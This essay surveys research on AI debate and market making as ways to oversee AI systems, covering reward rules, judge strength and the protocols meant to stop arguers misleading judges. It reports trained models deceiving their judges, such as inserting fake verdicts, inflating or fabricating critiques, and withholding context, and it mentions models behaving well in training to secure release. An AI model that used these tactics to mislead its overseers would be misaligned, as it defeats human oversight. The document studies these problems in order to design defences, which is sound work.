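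The last column matters for Grace's scheme, which pays whenever the client's answer switches. At $100 a switch, an expert who releases evidence in steps of 0.1 can expect $200, and one who uses steps of 0.05 can expect $450. A liar who plans ahead makes the most money by splitting information into arbitrarily small chunks. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger reports that Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, considered Grace's scheme and eventually decided it was untenable for this reason.

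Signed change and scoring gain don't have this problem, because the rewards for each step add up to the reward for the overall change. If the claim is true and the judge goes from 0.5 to 1, the signed change is 0.5 and the gain in log score is 1, however many pieces the arguer splits the argument into.

Another remedy is to square each change before adding it up. The fourth column of the table stays at 0.25 for every step size, and this is a special case of a general result. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define a person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. They prove that a rational person's expected movement always equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever evidence arrives and in whatever order.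 When the credence goes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

A rational person's expected value of p′ is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will land heads. Their credence starts at 0.25. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 0.5, and the second coin takes it to 1 or 0, for a total movement of 5/16 either way. If the first coin lands tails, it falls to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. Someone who learns the answer all at once also has an expected movement of 3/16. Without squaring the changes, the expected total would be 0.5 for someone who watches the tosses one by one, but 0.375 for someone who learns the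 answer all at once.

A reward based on squared changes would therefore give an arguer nothing extra for splitting its evidence, as long as the judge is rational and isn't misjudging the arguer. It would also give the arguer a reason to settle the question, which earns 0.25 on average, rather than stop after moving the judge from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, which earns 0.16. But moving the judge from 0.5 to 0.9 and back still earns 0.32, more than settling the question does.

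Real people's beliefs also move more than they should. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one question tended to have beliefs that moved a lot on others, so an overseer might be able to choose steadier judges. Some of the measured excess could come from inconsistent reporting. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same measure to language models and shows that reporting errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the movement at each step, which makes a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact.

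When the judge is human, presenting evidence in small pieces may bring back the extra reward. In experiments for *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained, saw one card, and stated the probability that it came from each deck. They overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, and they treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. Overreaction gave way to underreaction at cards that would justify a credence of about 0.64 in the more likely deck.

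According to the formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to these answers, a card that should move someone from 0.5 to 0.525 moves them to about 0.538, while a card that should move them from 0.5 to 0.9 moves them only to about 0.83. Under a squared-change reward, the weak card would earn 2.3 times what it should and the strong card about 0.7 times. When participants had to pay for cards, they also bought too many uninformative ones and too few informative ones.

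In the version published in 2024, Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern among 500 basketball fans, who overreacted to baskets scored early in a game and underreacted to those scored late. Neither the cards nor the baskets came from someone trying to persuade the participants. People might be more suspicious of an arguer who presents evidence a little at a time, but these experiments didn't test that.

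### Rewarding only the current step

Hubinger answers Christiano's objection by proposing a myopic arguer, which gives no weight to later rewards. If this arguer has a decisive document, it can earn 0.5 by showing it now, whereas hinting at its contents in steps of 0.05 would earn only 0.05 now. It therefore immediately releases everything that pushes the judge in its chosen direction. It reveals evidence for the other side only at a later step, when doing so moves the judge's belief the most.

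Mild impatience isn't enough. Suppose the arguer values the next step's reward at a fraction γ of the current one, and can split the document into pieces that move the judge by 0.25. The first piece earns 0.25 and the second earns 0.25γ. Half the time the second piece settles the question, and half the time it returns the judge to 0.5, where the process starts again. The value V of splitting the document is therefore

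V = 0.25 + 0.25γ + 0.5γ²V

Showing the whole document at once earns a reward of 0.5. Splitting it earns more whenever γ, the weight the arguer gives the next step relative to the current one, is above about 0.62. At γ = 0.9, splitting earns about 0.80. An arguer will therefore start to release its evidence in parts even when γ is only two-thirds.

Hubinger calls the need for myopia "more of a feature than a bug". Other training methods need some form of it too, because a model that plans across many training conversations could behave well in some of them to ensure its release and behave differently afterwards. In debate, the model has to plan within a conversation but not beyond it, so an overseer must work out how far ahead it is planning. In market making, the model shouldn't plan beyond the current argument, so an overseer only has to detect whether it is planning over several steps at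 all, which Hubinger expects to be considerably easier. Hubinger proposes using the predictor to help look for such planning and adding a penalty for it to the arguer's loss, but acknowledged in the discussion under the post that nobody yet knew whether this would work.

A reward for absolute change needs a myopic arguer, but myopia removes the protection that telescoping gives a reward for signed change. Suppose a true argument would move the judge from 0.5 to 0.7 permanently, and a misleading one would move the judge from 0.5 to 0.9 for a single turn. An arguer that cares about the total signed change over the conversation prefers the true argument if the misleading one's effect will reverse before the last reading. A myopic arguer prefers the misleading argument, because it earns 0.4 immediately and the arguer ignores the loss that follows.

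In Shah's coin example, the transcript was too short to show the judge every coin. Even with a long enough transcript, a myopic arguer might not reveal them all. If it always did, the predictor would learn to give the right total from the start, the prediction would stop moving, and the arguer would earn nothing. Shah suggested that an arguer would earn more by revealing a random coin some of the time and saying nothing the rest of the time, because the predictor could then never predict with certainty how much the judge would see.

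An example with one coin shows the effect. Suppose the coin landed heads, and the arguer has one turn to show it. The judge's final credence in heads will be 1 if the arguer shows the coin and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the arguer shows the coin with probability r, the best initial prediction of that credence is 0.5 + 0.5r. Showing the coin raises the prediction by 0.5(1 − r), and not showing it lowers the prediction by 0.5r. The reward is the size of the change in either direction, so the arguer's expected reward is r(1 − r). The arguer earns nothing if it always shows the coin and 0.25 if it shows it half the time.

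Hubinger replied that an arguer with this strategy isn't myopic in the intended sense. A myopic arguer takes the predictor as it is and chooses the argument that will move it furthest. An arguer that makes itself unpredictable so that the predictor learns less is considering how its behaviour affects the predictor's training. Shah answered that this was the part of the proposal most likely to fail, and guessed that the training wouldn't settle on the truth even with unlimited data and computing power. By contrast, Shah thought one could prove that two debaters training against each other would reach an equilibrium, because debate is zero-sum. Shah talked about writing a short program to test the coin example.

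The single-coin example gives Shah's worry some support. Suppose the predictor has learned that the arguer always shows the coin, and so predicts 1. On its only turn, the arguer can earn 0.5 by saying nothing, because a judge who hasn't seen the coin will answer 0.5. This requires no planning and no attempt to influence the predictor's training. The incentive to hide the coin comes from the last turn, because if there were more turns left, silence would earn nothing as long as the prediction was still based on the coin appearing later.

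### Stopping while the judge is wrong

Staying silent at the end can also earn reward when there is no predictor. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a buyer who wants to estimate the probability of an event and a seller who knows two relevant facts. The buyer's estimate starts at 0.1. The first fact raises it to 0.4, but the second adds context that lowers it to 0.2. For example, the event might be a company going bankrupt within a year, the first fact that the company missed a loan payment, and the second that the bank had agreed to let it pay late.

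The buyer pays for the improvement in its log score. If the company does go bankrupt, the missed payment alone is worth log₂(0.4) − log₂(0.1) = 2, and both facts together are worth log₂(0.2) − log₂(0.1) = 1. The seller therefore earns twice as much by leaving out the bank's agreement. Weighting both outcomes by the buyer's latest credence gives 0.449 for the missed payment alone and 0.064 for both facts, so the seller earns seven times as much by leaving out the agreement.

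Letting the buyer inspect the information before paying doesn't solve the problem. The buyer can read that the company missed a payment and work out what that implies, but can't tell from this fact how another fact would change that conclusion. A judge evaluating an AI's argument is in the same position.

The rewards in the example are very different under the other rules. In the table, the seller first reveals the missed payment, then either stops or adds the context.

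| Rule | Stops after the claim | Adds the context |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Squared change | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Signed change, "yes" side | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Final verdict, "yes" side | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Scoring gain, q = buyer's last credence | 0.449 | 0.064 |
| Scoring gain, q = 0.2 | −0.068 | 0.064 |

Signed change and the final verdict reward the seller for stopping before adding the context, even though neither rewards moving the buyer's belief away and back. Both depend on the last reading, and the seller can decide what the buyer knows by then. Absolute change rewards the seller for adding the context, because the correction is another movement, and Grace's scheme relies on this incentive. But absolute change also rewards the seller for misleading the buyer first. Revealing both facts in one message would earn 0.1, while revealing them separately earns 0.5. Squared change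 has the same flaw, since one message would earn 0.01 and two earn 0.13. Under squared change, splitting the facts makes no difference on average if the buyer understands how the seller chooses what to reveal, but this buyer doesn't.

The last two rows use the same scoring rule with different reference credences. When the reference is the buyer's own last credence, the seller earns most by stopping at 0.4. When the reference is 0.2, the credence that both facts support, the claim alone earns a negative reward because 0.4 is a worse forecast than the buyer's initial 0.1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore propose valuing each contribution only after all the information has arrived.

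A suspicious buyer can do better than the one in the example. In the full example, the bank has agreed to one in three missed payments, and the chance of bankruptcy is then 0.2. Otherwise it is 0.5, so a buyer who knows only that a payment was missed should put the chance at 0.4. Suppose the buyer also knows that the seller always knows about any agreement. A seller who could report that there was none would do so, raising the buyer's credence to 0.5. If the seller stays silent, the buyer can infer that the bank agreed and lower its credence to 0.2, so the seller gains nothing by hiding the agreement.

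This defence weakens quickly if the seller might not know what the bank decided. If the seller knows only half the time, silence could mean ignorance, and the buyer's best credence is 0.35. A seller who does know of an agreement can then gain by hiding it. A buyer who has never thought to ask whether the bank agreed has no defence, and an AI that knows much more than its judge can often leave out facts that the judge wouldn't think of.

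### The last word in a debate

An opponent can supply the missing context only if they have a turn left. In a sequential debate, the two sides take turns, so the second speaker can reply to everything the first has said, but the first cannot reply to the second's final speech.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured the advantage of going second. The debaters were GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all much weaker than today's best models. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is weaker than the debaters. The models debated 145 questions of morality or opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Each side gave three speeches of about 200 words.

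Each pair of models held 290 debates, taking turns to speak first. If the order made no difference, the second speaker should win about 145 of them and would have less than a 5% chance of winning 160 or more. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where GPT-o3 won 76% of the debates overall.

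Carro and colleagues also ran simultaneous debates, in which each side writes its speech for a round before seeing the other's. They showed the speeches to the judge in both orders and averaged the results. This gives both sides equal opportunities to attack, but each still has a final speech that the other can't answer.

The unanswered speech may not explain the whole advantage in sequential debates. The second speaker can also respond immediately to each earlier speech, and some of the advantage could come from the judge favouring whatever it reads last. Carro and colleagues couldn't test this by swapping the speeches, because the replies would no longer have made sense.

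The choice of sides may have helped the second speaker too. The first speaker picked a side after reading a description of a judge whose views Carro and colleagues had designed to conflict with the model's own. Models often abandoned their own view to please this judge, but the actual judge had no such personality and had instructions to be objective. Since models were generally more persuasive when defending what they believed, some first speakers had probably chosen the harder side to argue. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show how often the last speech led the judge to a wrong verdict.

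## Whether an opposing debater undoes the manipulation

The proposer, the AI that puts forward an answer, gains nothing from manipulating the judge if an opponent reverses the effect before the judge's belief is measured. Suppose a misleading argument raises the judge's belief in the answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and a good reply would lower it to 0.3. Under the final-verdict rule, the opponent earns 0.1 if it stays silent and 0.7 if it replies. A proposer that expects the reply has no reason to make the argument, because it would earn less than by saying nothing.

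Market making gets a similar effect by training a predictor to anticipate the reply. In debate, the judge hears the reply itself.

### What the opponent needs

To undo the manipulation, the opponent has to see the flaw in the misleading argument, explain it in the space it has left, and get a turn after that argument. The judge then has to recognise that the reply is right. Suppose each of these four conditions holds with probability 0.8, given that the earlier ones hold. The reply then succeeds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If the misleading argument leaves the judge's belief at 0.9 and a successful reply lowers it by 0.6, the average reward for manipulation is 0.9 − 0.41 × 0.6, or about 0.65. That is more than the reward for an honest argument that would leave the judge at 0.6, even though no single condition fails often. Honesty earns more only if the reply succeeds more than half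 the time.

An opponent can never answer manipulation in the final speech, and second speakers tend to win sequential debates. But an opponent with turns left can also fail to answer it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI debaters argue over who committed the crime in detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit biases in human judgement, by repeating an early impression, using faulty logic, adding jargon or making the speeches longer. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

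The rewriting moved people's choices towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four techniques seemed to work, but the samples were too small to establish an effect for any one of them. However, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the manipulation. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect. Hearing two sides didn't make people immune to manipulation, but the experiment can't show how much of the shift a reply would have reversed.

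### Google DeepMind's training experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic protects the judge over a long training run. In their mathematics experiment, one model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. It reasoned privately in each role, and the weaker judge saw only the finished solution and critique. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. A third run used the answer key as the reward, to show roughly how well training could go if every verdict were correct.

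| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling as it had in the baseline, and the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer. An overseer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points of accuracy.

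Crude tricks worked on the lone judge. The proposer inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic, used authoritative language, and declared problems flawed. The fake comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic took part, the proposer still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other tricks.

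Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand which tricks debate prevents or why. One plausible explanation is that a critic can point out a fake verdict, so writing one no longer earns reward. But the experiment didn't measure the judge's credence between the solution and the critique, so it couldn't show whether the solution raised it and the critique lowered it.

### When the critic manipulates the judge

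The opposing debater can manipulate the judge too. Kenton and colleagues report that in early runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, and accuracy then collapsed. The results they present come from runs that limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalized longer ones. The critic still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

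Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious mistakes. Training overrode this instruction, because the critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not it was correct. They partly accept this behaviour because, after training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so a dishonest critic does no harm as long as it makes those answers better. The word limit is a more serious problem, because it can stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

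Giving the proposer an extra turn to rebut the critic helped when the judge was easy to fool, but made no difference with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under fifty words. The critic then made up quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. A rebuttal from the proposer made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable and raised its accuracy almost to that of the standard judge without a rebuttal. The rebuttals also used many capital letters, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

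A critic that knows the truth may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate run, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions accurately when it gave the verdict itself. They suspect the critic struggled to learn what would persuade the judge because the judge was too inconsistent and too hard to sway.

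Wells and colleagues saw the critic's manipulation get worse during training in a concurrent 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues describe. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3-30B model in debates on mathematics problems. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think these results differed from their own partly because the model had already nearly mastered the problems, which led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning artificially.

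Answers can improve even while verdicts get worse. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic lowers these figures to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, so training still favours right answers.

### Whether the critic has to be trained

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated it with best-of-n selection. A model writes n answers, and the experimenter keeps the one the judge scores highest. Increasing n selects more strongly for answers the judge scores highly, without changing the model's weights. The experimenter can increase n separately for the proposer and the critic.

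Arcadia Alignment used 28 problems from programming contests, visual puzzles and formal mathematics in the proof language Lean. For each problem, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions the judge favored raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, as DeepMind also found without a critic. Adding a critic reversed this pattern and also improved accuracy on the Lean problems. On the visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, so selecting for a weak judge's approval doesn't always lower accuracy.

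Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference on any of the three kinds of problem. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean problems. Selecting the best rebuttals added almost nothing. On the Lean problems, letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

These results suggest that an ordinary prompted critic may be enough. Yet in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn during training were no better than no critic. Both findings may be right, because picking the best of ten answers is mild pressure compared with a long training run, in which a proposer can discover a trick that works on every problem. A critic that never changes can't learn to expose that trick. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that training the critic might matter only once the proposer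 has learned to exploit the untrained one. Its estimates also became noisier as it selected critiques more strictly, so it could have missed a small benefit.

The critics also worked without private reasoning. They often announced several flaws, realised these weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. By that point, the judge had good reason to doubt them. An opponent may therefore see the flaw, have space to explain it, and still lose because of its earlier mistakes.

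### How strong the judge has to be

Weak judges have trouble using even an honest critic. When Elasky and colleagues tested debate verdicts as possible training rewards, their critic could agree with the proposer, so it had no incentive to attack a correct answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extends this work and covers eight combinations of models and tasks.

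The scores below range from 0 to 1 and average the judge's performance on correct answers and on incorrect ones. Each pair lists the debating model first and the judge second. "Answer only" means the judge read only the proposed solution, and "one critique" means it also read the critic's opening speech.

| Models and task | Full debate | One critique | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
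| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, maths | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, maths | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, maths | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
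| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. The exceptions were the two rows with the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, and the row with the gpt-oss pair on code. In code and logic, most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. A reader objected that this kind of score can favour debate because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results by averaging the judge's accuracy on right answers with its accuracy on wrong answers, and the gains in those five rows remained, ranging from 5.8 to 14.3 percentage points.

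Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though. When the gpt-oss judge assessed mathematics, debate beat consultancy because consultancy had made the judge worse. The judge did slightly better with the answer alone than with a full debate. Debate clearly helped in only four rows when compared with reading the answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge must be above a capability threshold, which depends on the task. They say the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it has nothing to add, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They examined transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict on code or logic. Where debate helped, the judge had checked the claims itself in at least 91% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates,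 where it seems to have treated the second opinion as a substitute for checking.

Even the better judges often agreed with the critic when it was wrong. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop probably reflects harder questions, since critics make their mistakes on those. But a critic trying to mislead this judge would have started with an advantage. Weak AI judges may also be a poor guide to how people respond to debate, because debate helped human judges more reliably in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

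Rebuttals added little, changing the score by less than 0.02 in seven of the eight rows and lowering it by 0.05 in the other. For labelling answers, a single critique therefore works about as well and takes less compute. The result is weaker evidence about manipulation, because neither side had been trained to deceive the judge and the critic was free to agree. A rebuttal has the most to correct when the previous speaker has just misled the judge, as in DeepMind's runs with the weakened judge.

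### Measuring whether the truth pays

A judge's accuracy doesn't show directly whether an AI gains by lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a measure that does, the agent score difference:

log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the judge's credence in the true answer after an AI has argued for it. The experimenter then reruns the conversation with the AI arguing for the false answer, and p(false) is the judge's credence in that answer. The two credences come from different conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A positive difference means that the AI gets more reward for telling the truth.

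A judge who believes whatever it hears is very accurate if the AI happens to be honest. But both credences are 1, so the agent score difference is 0, and the reward gives the AI no incentive to stay honest.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 primary-school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o mini was the only judge, and the advisers were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some with a calculator. All these models are far behind today's. For the reported scores, the researchers replaced the logarithm, which can become infinite, with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule based on squared errors. By their formula, the resulting score is twice the gap between p(true) and p(false).

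| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap in credence |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 1.235 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

With no adviser, the AI's score depends on how much the judge already agrees with its answer, so the gap of 0.62 reflects what the judge could work out alone. Consultancy removed most of that advantage for the truth. A single argument did almost no harm, so the damage seems to have come from the conversation, in which the consultant answered the judge's questions. An adviser that can respond to the judge's particular doubts may be more dangerous than one that only makes a single argument.

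Debate increased the gap by only 0.07 to 0.09 compared with no adviser. This is modest evidence in favour of debate, since the test used 100 easy questions and one weak judge. The failure of consultancy was much larger and appeared in all four versions. The number of turns, and whether the debaters spoke in sequence or simultaneously, made no significant difference. The judge's credence was measured only at the end of each conversation, so it is unclear whether the errors the consultants produced would have lasted or soon faded.

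### Flaws that the opponent cannot locate

An opponent sometimes knows that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Beth Barnes's 2020 post *Debate update* describes experiments with human debaters and judges in which dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Similarly, a programmer reviewing an enormous, tangled function can be almost certain that it contains a bug without being able to find it, and perhaps the function's author can't find it either.

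Debate on hard questions works by narrowing the dispute. Two AIs arguing about a large software change might move from the whole change to one function, then to one call to a library, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge then has to check only the installed version. If the opponent doesn't know which part is faulty, it may narrow the dispute to a part that is fine.

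*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the fault. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability for each one. The prover must then choose a sub-claim and state whether the estimate is too high, too low or correct. The two repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.

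A prover gains little by hiding a flaw it can't locate. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains that the estimator can learn to give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. The prover's guesses about which way the estimates are wrong are then no better than chance, so its average reward is close to zero.

An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't change the answer. Suppose a proof has 20 independent steps, all necessary and correct. An estimator that gives each step a probability of 0.95 is only 0.05 too low on each, but multiplying these estimates can give the whole proof a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The same errors wouldn't change the answer for an argument that needs only most of its 20 pieces of evidence to hold up. The protocol rejects unstable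 arguments even when they are true, which makes it less useful but doesn't let false claims through. A July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

### The instance-optimal protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the estimates with random checks. Suppose a proposer claims that most of the 99 correct, published papers on a subject support a certain method, and lists 66 that do. If the overall claim is false, at most 49 papers really support the method, so at least 17 of the 66 entries must be false. A critic can pick one of the 66 at random and, without knowing in advance which entries are false, have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false one.

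If the proposer had listed only 50 supporting papers, a single false entry would overturn the majority, and a random check would find it only one time in 50. The protocol therefore lets the critic object that the argument is too sensitive to small mistakes. If the objection is correct, the proposer loses immediately.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ. The critic gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of mistakes large enough to change the answer has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this rule. In the first example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the second, each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. The critic picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so when the main claim is false, it has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim.

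One round of the protocol works as follows.

1. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true.
2. The critic calculates ρ. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights.
4. The two repeat the process on that sub-claim, until they reach one that the judge can check directly.

If there are d levels, a false claim loses each run with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ is now the limit. With a limit of 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so 191 runs would catch a false claim with 95% probability. Checking every sub-claim at the bottom would take 99³ checks, or nearly a million. An honest proposer always wins if it knows the right answers and can find an argument within the limit.

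Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that false claims lose on average across many questions, and the estimator may have to adapt to the prover's particular strategy. The new guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. "Instance-optimal" means that no protocol that learns about the judge only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better on the same question. Li and colleagues prove that the number of verdicts any such protocol needs also grows like ρ^d.

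The protocol removes the first of the opponent's requirements, since the critic needs to understand only the argument's structure. The tradeoff is that it rejects true claims that rest on a narrow margin or a long chain of necessary steps. It is unknown whether most important questions have arguments without these weaknesses. Barnes made this point about the earlier protocol in the discussion under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, and didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are.

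### When the judge makes mistakes

Stability protects against errors in the sub-claims, but the proof by Li and colleagues still assumes that the judge checks the last simple point correctly. If a proposer can push the judge's credence on that point, the guarantee no longer holds. A reader of the post on prover-estimator debate asked what would happen if people systematically rated pleasant-sounding claims as more probable. Irving replied that such a bias could break the protocol, but that some designs might withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

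Even a few wrong verdicts could cause many mistakes in training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model debaters that answer one question after another and see only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers. They construct problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is reliable, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k of the verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels cause roughly k extra mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. If d is 10, then 20 wrong verdicts might cause around 200 mistakes, compared with a few dozen in ordinary learning.

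These are worst cases, and real training might do much better. Lechner and colleagues also found problems that opposing debaters can't learn to solve but cooperating ones can, because cooperating debaters can choose arguments that reveal how the judge decides. Still, the worst-case result is a reason to worry about an opponent that reverses most pushes but not all, because the proposer can learn many wrong answers from the few that last until the reading.

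## Whether manipulated prediction markets correct themselves

In a debate, the overseer appoints an opponent to answer misleading arguments. A prediction market has no appointed opponent, so it depends on traders who notice a wrong price and trade against it for profit. Economists have deliberately moved prices to test whether traders would correct them. In some markets, traders reversed the change within hours, while in others more than half of it remained two months later.

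### Why a wrong price should attract correction

Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election, and a supporter buys contracts until the price reaches 60 cents. Contracts on the candidate losing are then 10 cents too cheap, so anyone who knows the true chance can profit by buying them, which brings the candidate's price back down. The supporter pays for these profits, and to hold the price at 60 cents has to keep buying for as long as people are willing to bet the other way.

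*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adapts a well-known model of trading by the economist Albert Kyle to argue that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate.

1. Some people trade for reasons unrelated to the event's probability, such as a hunch or a need for cash. Economists call them noise traders, and informed traders profit at their expense.
2. The people who set the price see only the total of all orders. Heavy buying may come from informed traders, so it raises the price, but it raises it less when noise is the likelier explanation.
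3. A manipulator joins the market. It wants trading profits too, but it also suffers a loss that grows with the square of the gap between the price and its target. The others know roughly what target to expect but not the exact one.
4. The others subtract the orders they expect. If such a manipulator usually buys 200 contracts, net buying of 200 carries no news and leaves the price alone.
5. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's orders acts as extra noise. Informed traders can trade more without giving themselves away, so they earn more.
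6. Higher profits lead more people to research the event, and their trades bring the price closer to the truth.

The textbook version of Kyle's model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the starting price is typically off by 20 cents, noise traders' orders typically leave a net 100 contracts bought or sold, and anyone can learn the contract's true value for $5. A single informed trader would make $10 before that cost, while two would make $4.71 each, so only one does the research. That trader's orders reduce the typical error to about 14 cents. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders then raise the noise from 100 contracts to 300, four informed traders would make $6 each before the research cost and five would make $4.47, so four do the research and the typical error falls to about 9 cents. The error would have stayed at 14 cents without the three additional researchers, so the whole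 improvement comes from the traders the manipulator's money attracts.

Hanson claimed in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that rich manipulators with a political agenda would be good for markets on climate change. Knowledge Problem's *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend* describes the manipulator as someone who subsidises informed traders.

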